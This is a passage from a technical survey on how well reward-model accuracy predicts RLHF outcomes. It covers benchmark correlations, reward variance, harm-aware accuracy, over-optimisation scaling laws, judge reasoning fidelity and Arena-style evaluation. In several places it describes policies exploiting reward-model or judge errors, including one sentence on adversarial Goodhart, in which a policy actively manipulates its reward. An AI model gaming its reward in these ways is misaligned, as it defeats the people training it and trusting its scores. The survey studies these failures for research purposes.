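The correlation across these experiments depends heavily on which reward models are included. For all 17, the Pearson correlation between the published RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.72. The correlation falls to 0.21 without the worst reward model, which scored 6.1 on the benchmark, partly because the remaining 16 still include reward models of different origins. Among the 12 reward models in the first two rows, the correlation is 0.88, and it stays at 0.88 without the worst one. Within the first row alone it is −0.26, which means little because the policies are so close together.

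This is good evidence for using accuracy to reject bad reward models. When origins and prompts match, a reward model that scores 22 on RewardBench 2 is clearly a worse choice than one that scores 60. But a developer can't tell from the benchmark whether a reward model that scores 68 is better than one that scores 56, and the scores can be badly misleading for a reward model from another family. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model, instead of using the released reward model directly.

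Accuracy also doesn't measure some properties of a reward model that affect PPO. Razin and colleagues (2025) studied one of these, how widely the reward model's scores vary across the policy's own answers.

### Can a reward model be too accurate?

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones did. They studied long answers to factual questions and trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved each reward model at different points in its training to get a range of accuracies, then used the saved models to train T5 policies of three sizes with PPO. They found the same pattern across sizes and tasks.

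The study's main weakness is that it scored the policies with three separate reward models that the paper describes as highly accurate, but which were barely more accurate than the best reward models under test.

| Task | Accuracy of the tested reward models | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

A judge that is wrong on 22 to 30% of its own test cases may be too inaccurate to show whether the most accurate reward model really trained a worse policy. The policy could also score well by producing answers that exploit the judge's errors.

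A "moderate" reward model is also likely to win this comparison by chance. If accuracy had no effect on the policy, the most accurate of ten reward models would train the best policy only one time in ten. Showing that high accuracy does harm would require repeated runs in which the most accurate reward models consistently did worse. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report neither a correlation coefficient nor results from repeated runs.

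They suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give rewards better suited to the task. But the patterns they describe vary between tasks. For the smallest policy, the reward model that worked best gave higher rewards than the most accurate one on relevance and factuality, but lower rewards on completeness. Policies trained with it drifted less from the starting model than those trained with the most accurate one on relevance, but more on factuality and completeness. An explanation would have to be quite flexible to fit all of these patterns.

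The study used small, older models, one dataset and one reward model architecture, so it does not establish a general rule that moderate accuracy is best. Wen and colleagues found a positive relationship between accuracy and policy quality over a wide range, and Malik and colleagues found a plateau among matched reward models rather than a clear decline.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar reversal with newer models on a creative writing task. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers and writes a verdict on which is better, instead of giving each answer a score. As their gold judge, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on story preferences inferred from Reddit votes. It agreed with 79% of held-out preferences.

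They used the gold judge's labels to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in two versions at each size. Answer-Only judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning to give a verdict immediately. Thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. The Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size.

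Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies through online DPO, with each judge choosing between pairs of new stories from the current policy. They had the gold judge compare stories from the trained policies and used its choices to compute Elo ratings, where a larger gap means a higher expected win rate. In seven of the eight settings with matched policy and judge sizes, the policy trained with the less accurate Answer-Only judge reached the higher peak rating. The average gap across all eight was 126 points. The gap was significantly above zero in five settings, but the statistical test did not account for variation between training runs.

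Training the same judge for longer could also make it worse at training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a Thinking judge with 4 billion parameters at seven points while its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The checkpoint at 79.2% trained a better policy than the final one. The checkpoints have the same size and format, but they come from a single training run, so the result doesn't show that accuracy above 79% is generally harmful.

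There is also some evidence that a more accurate judge trains a better policy. Training a 4-billion-parameter Answer-Only judge made it substantially more accurate than the off-the-shelf version, and its policy reached a peak rating of 961, compared with 476 for the off-the-shelf judge's policy. With Thinking judges, the trained judge's policy peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the off-the-shelf judge's policy. Which judge is better can therefore depend on when policy training stops.

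It is uncertain whether people would agree that the Answer-Only judges trained better policies. The gold judge was itself an Answer-Only Qwen3 model, so it may share preferences with the smaller Answer-Only judges. Raychev and colleagues had another, larger Qwen3 model compare stories from two of the settings. It preferred the Answer-Only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%), close to an even split. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge's ratings would correspond to win rates for the Answer-Only policy of about 69% in one setting and 82% in the other, compared with 42.5% and 62.5% from the second judge.

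Repetition across the stories is another reason for caution. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the Answer-Only policy's best checkpoint had the same opening line. The gold judge compared stories one pair at a time, so its ratings would not directly penalise this repetition.

The study therefore shows that a judge can be more accurate on recorded stories and still train a model that does worse by the same gold standard. It doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training, because the versions with and without reasoning were also trained differently.

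### Which test pairs predict the outcome

Accuracy might be a more useful guide if the test pairs were chosen better. Wen and colleagues first tested whether the prompts should match the policy's intended use. Matching helped a lot for mathematics under best-of-N, where accuracy on mathematics pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics prompts, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other categories. Under PPO, however, accuracy on mathematics was the worst predictor of the mathematics outcome, with a correlation of 0.15. They suggest that PPO training on one kind of prompt also affects the policy's answers to other kinds.

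They also had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the test prompts without changing their meaning. The correlation under PPO weakened steadily as more prompts changed, while best-of-N was less sensitive to the rewording.

Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing a reward model on answers from the policy it will train. Replacing the original RewardBench answers with the policy's answers lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 under best-of-N and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 under PPO.

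The quality of the answers mattered more than which model wrote them. The most informative pairs for best-of-N had a preferred answer of middling quality and a poor rejected one, while those for PPO had an excellent preferred answer and a middling rejected one. This makes sense if PPO pushes the policy further, so that the reward model more often compares good answers with even better ones. A benchmark full of obvious errors would not test how well the reward model makes those comparisons.

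Using five answers per prompt instead of two also raised the correlation between accuracy and outcome slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 under best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 under PPO. These gains are smaller than the uncertainty in the two-answer figures, which is about 0.04 to 0.05. If the number of human comparisons is fixed, adding answers means using fewer prompts. In simulations of that trade-off, extra answers still helped under best-of-N, with quickly diminishing returns, but gave no significant benefit under PPO.

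All of these outcomes rely on a reward model as the gold standard. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes instead. It introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first has 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 language models, with votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from anonymous models. The second has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, and a program can check whether each answer is correct.

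To find out which scores predict success, Frick and colleagues used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's top choice became the winner of a preference pair, and an answer at a randomly chosen rank among the 16 became the loser. They trained the nine policies on these pairs with DPO, put them on Chatbot Arena, and collected 12,190 votes over six days, including votes on three comparison models without this training.

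The choice of reward model made a modest difference. The best policy had an Arena score of 1216 and the worst 1172, so the best would win about 56% of comparisons between them. The starting model scored 1178, slightly above four of the nine trained policies, though those differences are within the margin of error. A larger reward model did not always produce a better policy, since a policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model scored 1204 and one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version scored 1173.

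Accuracy on the human preference pairs was the best predictor of the Arena scores. Frick and colleagues also tested whether a reward model ranked the 20 language models in the same order as the voters did, but this agreement had almost no correlation with the Arena scores. Averaging over many answers can hide mistakes on individual pairs, and training uses individual pairs. For example, the reward model behind the best policy agreed with only 66.6% of individual votes, although its ranking of the 20 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the voters' ranking.

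Accuracy on the checkable answers also predicted the Arena scores, but less well. The published averages give a Pearson correlation of about 0.60. The Arena measures votes, and people don't always vote for the correct answer. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for the effects of style, the correlations with human preference measures fell slightly, while those with the correctness measures stayed the same.

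How results from different kinds of prompts were combined also mattered. Frick and colleagues put the scores for six categories, such as coding and mathematics, on a common scale. Scores near a reward model's weakest category predicted the outcome better than its average did. For example, a reward model that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in five categories and 2 below in the sixth has a higher mean than one that is average in all six. But a policy trained with the first model could exploit its weakness in the sixth category.

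With this emphasis on weak categories, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score reached 0.80, although the paper's conclusion gives 0.77. Because there were only nine reward models, a standard 95% confidence interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.29 to 0.96. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics and ways of combining them on the same nine outcomes, so the best correlation is probably somewhat too high. The test pairs and most of the training prompts also came from Chatbot Arena, so PPE may predict Arena votes better than it predicts other outcomes.

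RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results, but this doesn't mean that a low score is a good sign. Frick and colleagues had selected popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, which already excluded the bad ones. RewardBench's ranking of the remaining models did not help predict the Arena results. The first group in the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues shows a similar pattern.

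Benchmarks can also disagree about which reward model is best. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, the three reward models that performed alike under best-of-N had these accuracies:

| Reward model learned from | RewardBench | PPE human preferences | Under PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 71.7% | 59.3% | Did not quickly degrade |
| Share of votes, with predicted variation | 73.2% | 57.7% | Quickly degraded |
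| Majority vote | 75.9% | 57.1% | Quickly degraded |

The two benchmarks rank the reward models in opposite orders, and the PPE order fits the PPO results better. With only three reward models, the better fit could easily be a coincidence. RewardBench was still of some use in the same study, since the new reward models that Fang and colleagues proposed scored 78 to 82% on it and did better than all three under best-of-N.

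### The correlations side by side

These correlations come from different sets of reward models and different measures of success, so a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean a better benchmark. A set that includes very bad reward models will usually produce a higher correlation than a set of only good ones.

| Study | Training or selection method | Relationship between accuracy and outcome | What was held fixed |
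|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-N | Spearman 0.75 | Starting policy, reward model size and training pairs |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO without a KL penalty | Spearman 0.61 | Starting policy, reward model size and training pairs |
| Malik and colleagues | Best of 16, 113 reward models | Pearson 0.87 | Model that wrote the answers |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO, 17 reward models | Pearson 0.72, or 0.21 without the worst | Starting policy and PPO prompts |
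| Malik and colleagues | PPO, 12 reward models | Pearson 0.88 | As above, plus reward model family and similar training prompts |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO on the starting model's answers | Pearson up to 0.80 for PPE accuracy, negative for RewardBench | Starting policy, prompts and sampled answers |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | PPO | No coefficient, best results at moderate accuracy | Dataset and reward model architecture |
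| Fang and colleagues | Best-of-N and PPO | No coefficient, similar under best-of-N but not under PPO | Starting policy, reward model size and preference dataset |
| Raychev and colleagues | Online DPO | No coefficient, less accurate type of judge ahead in 7 of 8 settings | Policy size and judge size within each comparison |

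## What does reward model accuracy leave out, and can the metric be repaired?

Reward model accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks recorded answers. The result of RLHF also depends on how far apart the scores are, how often the policy writes answers that the reward model gets wrong, and how the reward model scores the new kinds of answer that the policy learns to write. Researchers have proposed metrics that take some of this into account. Several predict the outcome of training better than accuracy does, but the evidence comes from small sets of reward models.

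### Scores that are too close together

Suppose a policy gives one of three answers to a prompt, each with equal probability, and two reward models score the answers as follows.

| | Poor answer | Fair answer | Good answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 of 3 |

Policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO, raise or lower an answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. If every answer has its own logit, a small training step changes the logit of answer y in proportion to

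π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward of the policy's answers )

Under the first reward model, the good answer scores 0.01 above the average, so its logit rises by 0.0033 (times the step size). Under the second, which is less accurate, the good answer scores 0.5 above the average and its logit rises by 0.167, fifty times as much.

Longer training doesn't remove the difference if there is a KL penalty. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy writes the good answer 37% of the time under the first reward model and 99.9% of the time under the second.

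Normalising the rewards can remove this effect. If the first reward model compresses its scores by the same factor on every prompt, dividing them all by one constant is enough. If it compresses them only on some prompts, the scores have to be rescaled prompt by prompt. The original form of GRPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, does this by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. In the example, this rescaling cuts the factor of fifty to about 1.15. But it also magnifies random error in the scores, and an error of 0.02 is enough to reverse the first reward model's ranking.

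In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores by reward variance, the variance of the reward over answers sampled from the policy. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two sampled answers. In the example, it is 0.000067 for the first reward model and 0.127 for the second.

They proved that low reward variance makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

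C · (average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

where C depends on the size of the increase, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. When variance is low, the training objective is almost flat around the starting policy, and the proof shows that it can't quickly become steeper as training proceeds.

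This is a lower bound, so low variance rules out fast progress, but high variance doesn't guarantee it. The bound also assumes exact gradients and very small steps. For the simpler case where every answer has its own logit, Razin and colleagues proved that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided the inaccurate model scores one good answer far above the rest.

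Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may clearly separate one policy's typical answers but give another policy's answers nearly equal scores. This may partly explain why reward models in the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues did worse when they came from a different post-trained model than the policy.

### How well variance predicts the outcome

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a Pythia-2.8B policy, using ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose answers came from the policy. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, and normalised all the reward models to a common scale.

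| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on recorded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They trained the policy three times with each reward model and measured how much the true reward rose after the first of six passes through the prompts. This rise had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on recorded answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The compressed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did.

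The compressed model accounts for part of this pattern. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers are almost perfectly correlated (0.999), so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. The compressed model separates them and is good evidence that accuracy alone isn't enough. But developers would rarely encounter a reward model like it, and the correlations might be quite different in an ordinary selection. With six reward models, a standard 95% confidence interval around 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98, and the one around −0.51 includes positive values.

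The advantage of high variance is also mainly speed. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM directly. With more training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

High variance doesn't make up for poor accuracy either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. The one with the lowest RewardBench score, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in the true reward. The best reward model also differed between policies.

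How to train reward models with higher variance is still an open problem. Multiplying every score by a constant raises the variance but also amplifies noise in the gradient estimates, and in preliminary experiments it didn't change the results.

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so none of this applies to it, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. In the example with three answers, best-of-2 with the second reward model picks the poor answer over the fair one whenever it draws those two, which happens 22% of the time. With the first reward model, it always picks the fair answer from that pair.

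### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used the logit formula above to work out which reward errors affect training. They classify errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by their effect on the growth of the true reward.

| Error in the reward | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best answer | Harmful | The policy can learn to write the bad answer |
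| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy can get stuck on it |
| An answer gets a wrong score below the policy's average | Usually benign | The answer loses probability anyway |
| An answer the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign | The answer hardly affects the updates |
| A mediocre answer that is more common than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial | The policy doesn't get stuck on the mediocre answer |

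Surprisingly, a reward model's error can be beneficial. In an example with invented probabilities, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and 79 bad ones each have −1. The last two columns give the first change in each answer's logit, using the true rewards and then using a reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Change with true rewards | Change with the error |
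|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | +0.016 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 20% | 0.8 | +0.284 | −0.004 |
| Each bad answer | 1% | −1 | −0.004 | −0.0002 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre answer's logit rises about 18 times as fast as the best answer's, because the policy writes the mediocre answer much more often. The best answer therefore loses probability at first, even though its logit rises. Once the policy writes the mediocre answer almost every time, the rewards vary little and training becomes very slow. With the error, only the best answer's logit rises. Shang and colleagues proved that the delay caused by the mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

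The theorem assumes a single prompt and answers that share no features. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning to write the mediocre answer doesn't necessarily hinder learning the best one. But if the two answers push the network's parameters in opposite directions, the policy may never learn to write the best answer.

Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two checkable constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. In other cases, the model learned both constraints quickly from partial credit and failed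 to learn from the all-or-nothing reward.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned this classification into a metric called harm-aware accuracy. An example counts as correct if

highest score of a rejected answer < the larger of (score of the preferred answer, policy's average score on the prompt)

Suppose the policy's own answers to a prompt score 0.5 on average. If the preferred answer scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3, ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy does not, since training would make both answers less likely. If the two answers instead score 0.6 and 0.7, respectively, both metrics count an error.

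The rule can be too lenient. If the preferred answer is the best available, scoring it below average does harm, but the pair still counts as correct. And if the recorded answers come from much weaker models than the policy, a reward model could score all of them below the policy's average and get 100% accuracy regardless of how it ranked them.

To test the metric, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher Spearman correlation with the gain in true reward than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually came closer to the best available result. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 for all four language models and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 could easily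 arise by chance.

The trends were similar when a GPT model, rather than ArmoRM, judged win rates. A variant that gave more weight to answers the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help. The choice of test pairs mattered more, since accuracy on pairs from the policy's own training prompts predicted the outcome much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did. Shang and colleagues suspect there is a limit to what any metric based only on rankings can predict.

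### What happens under optimisation pressure

Harm-aware accuracy and reward variance both describe the policy at the start of training, but training changes which answers the policy writes. An error on a rare answer is benign only while the answer stays rare. Under the theorem behind this category of benign errors, an answer must be rarer at the start if training runs longer, or errors on it can't be safely ignored.

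Over-optimisation occurs when a policy trains so far against an imperfect reward that its true quality falls while its score keeps rising. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using GPT-3-era models at OpenAI. They labelled comparisons with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

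The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these curves fit well:

best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold score under best-of-N peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. The score falls back to zero when d is 4, which corresponds to about 24 million answers. Halving b doubles the peak score and moves the peak to d = 4. Larger proxies had smaller values of b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

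They attribute a and b to two different Goodhart effects. Regressional Goodhart comes from random noise in the proxy score, the case that Wen and colleagues analysed. Picking the highest score partly selects for noise that happened to raise the score. Accuracy captures this effect because it falls as the noise grows. Normally distributed noise slows the rise in true reward but can never make the true reward fall.

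Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike the ones the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to prefer length. The policy then lengthens its answers past the point where length helps. A test set drawn from the same data as the training pairs can't reveal this error, because longer answers are better there too.

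Held-out performance still gives some indication of robustness. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss were equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. They also found that a KL penalty kept the policy from drifting as far but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

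The experiments didn't cover adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy actively manipulates its reward, because the models of 2022 weren't capable of it. Gao and colleagues caution that their curves may not hold for models that are.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) replaced the gold score with win rates against the dataset's answers, as judged by GPT-4. The PPO formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for length during training changed the win rate at a given KL divergence but didn't stop the eventual decline, and may have made it worse. Chen and colleagues likewise saw win rate fall during DPO while ranking accuracy was still rising.

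How far a policy can safely move also depends on how much preference data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If p is one in a thousand, the limit stops rising once drift reaches about 1.9 nats with 3,000 comparisons, or about 6.4 nats with 300,000, so a hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by only about 80%.

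To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As they increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M. Returns clearly diminished quickly, but the exact form is uncertain because, for the smallest proxy, the square root explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0%. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they don't show that the law holds when training changes the policy.

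### Checking the judge's reasons

Some generative reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so researchers can check the reasons too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a user who froze during a presentation, one kind and constructive, the other clinical. A judge that prefers the kind answer because it has bullet points has reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, and a policy trained by that judge may learn to write bullet points.

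They call this spurious correctness, and measure its opposite with a fidelity score, the share of all pairs where both the verdict and the reasons are right. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, writes a reference explanation for each pair. For HelpSteer3, a dataset with written comments from human raters, it does this by combining those comments. It then checks whether the judge's reasons include the decisive points.

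Two judges with almost equal accuracy prompted the work. RRM-32B gave the right verdict on 74.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs and Qwen3-14B on 74.1%. But RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. When each judge supervised the training of a Qwen3-8B policy, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving and the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Lai and colleagues propose R-Align, a training method that rewards a judge only if its verdict and its reasons are both right. The table compares R-Align with training on verdicts alone. The policy's score is its average over eight benchmarks, which was 53.9 before training.

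| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Fidelity score on HelpSteer3 | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with R-Align | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained with R-Align | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

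R-Align produced the best policy at both sizes. The fidelity score had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the policy's average score, compared with 0.37 for accuracy. This is the most impressive figure for any proposed repair, but it rests on very few models. Lai and colleagues don't say how many, but their published scores reproduce the correlations if there were seven judges, the six in the table and RRM-32B. All seven trained the same policy.

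Much of the contrast comes from RRM-32B, which had fairly high accuracy but the lowest fidelity score and a poor policy. Recalculating the correlations from the six judges in the table gives different results.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all judges | Fidelity, all judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
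| PPE human preferences | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity is still ahead on all three benchmarks, but with six judges the remaining differences could be due to chance. RRM-32B is a fair test, since a good metric should identify a judge that ruins a policy, but one case can't show how often fidelity would succeed where accuracy fails. The six other judges are also closely related, and Lai and colleagues trained two of them to do well on a measure very close to the fidelity score.

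The score depends heavily on Gemini-3-Pro, which writes the reference reasons and decides whether a judge's reasons match them. Its decisions agreed well with those of human annotators (F1 of 0.90), but that check covered only 53 cases, all from one judge. A judge could also lose points for a valid reason that the reference explanation doesn't mention. The reasons a judge writes also aren't necessarily what determined its verdict.

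The correlation does not appear to have been independently replicated yet, but other work supports the diagnosis behind it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared judges' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3 and found that models often gave the right verdict with a flawed critique. This was very rare in mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a similar repair, which multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the judge's list of reasons matches the human one.

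Checking reasons can't help with reward models that output only a number or judges that give a verdict without explanation. For example, the Answer-Only judges that trained the higher-rated story writers in the experiments by Raychev and colleagues would have no fidelity score.

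## How is the quality of generated answers judged directly?

Accuracy metrics, even corrected ones, only predict how good a policy's answers will be. Evaluators can also sample the answers and judge them directly. The main methods differ in who or what judges, and in whether each answer is compared with another model's answer or scored on its own.

| Method | Judge | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
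| Side-by-side comparison | Recruited raters | Win rate | Raters' time |
| Public voting | Visitors to a website | Rating for each model | Waiting for enough votes |
| Comparison with a fixed baseline | Judge model | Win rate against one model | One or two judge calls per prompt |
| Rubric | Usually a judge model | Share of the available points | Experts' time to write criteria |
| Gold reward model | Scoring model | Average score or win rate | Very little once the model exists |
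| Programmatic check | Computer program | Share of instructions followed | Very little |

### Votes by people

In a side-by-side comparison, recruited raters choose between two models' answers to each prompt. Evaluators hide the models' names and shuffle the order of the answers.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, opens this procedure to the public. A visitor types any prompt, and the platform picks two models to answer it, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they chose comparisons over scores because it is hard to get so many people to apply the same grading scale.

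Arena had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), over 3 million by the following year. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard listed 427 models and was based on 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, choosing the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. The ratings use the scale of chess ratings, on which, as Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, set out, a gap converts to a win probability like this:

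P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The table applies the formula to the leader in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a rating of 1,527.

| Opponent | Rating | Gap | Expected win rate for Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (5th) | 1,507 | 20 | 52.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 1,493 | 34 | 54.9% |
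| Granite 4.1 8B, a small model | 1,305 | 222 | 78.2% |

Fourteen places on the leaderboard therefore amount to about five extra wins in every hundred votes.

The platform can show new and leading models more often than others, and the fit reweights the votes to compensate. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before a model gets a public rating. Since July 2026, Arena (2026) has also published automatic scores for models still waiting for human votes.

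Since May, the ratings have also included votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site converts into battles, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Prompts in these chats are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Visitors favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias.

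### Judge models and a fixed baseline

Live voting is too expensive to repeat for every checkpoint of a model in development. AlpacaEval replaces the voters with a judge model and the changing opponents with one baseline. In the procedure described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the evaluated model and the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the same 805 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. It reads the two answers to each prompt in random order and gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

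Arena-Hard uses more demanding prompts. Version 2.0 has 500 difficult queries, such as software problems and logic puzzles, and 250 creative writing requests, all from Arena users. The judge first writes its own answer, then compares the two models' answers on a five-point scale from a clear loss to a clear win. It does this twice, swapping the order of the models' answers the second time, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes.

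Comparing each model with a fixed baseline takes far fewer judgements than comparing every model with every other. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), evaluating 22 models on Arena-Hard took 16,500 judgements with one baseline and 173,250 with all pairs.

### Removing the effect of length

Judge models tend to prefer longer answers, so a model can raise its AlpacaEval score by writing more. Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

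P(model wins on prompt x) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ_x )

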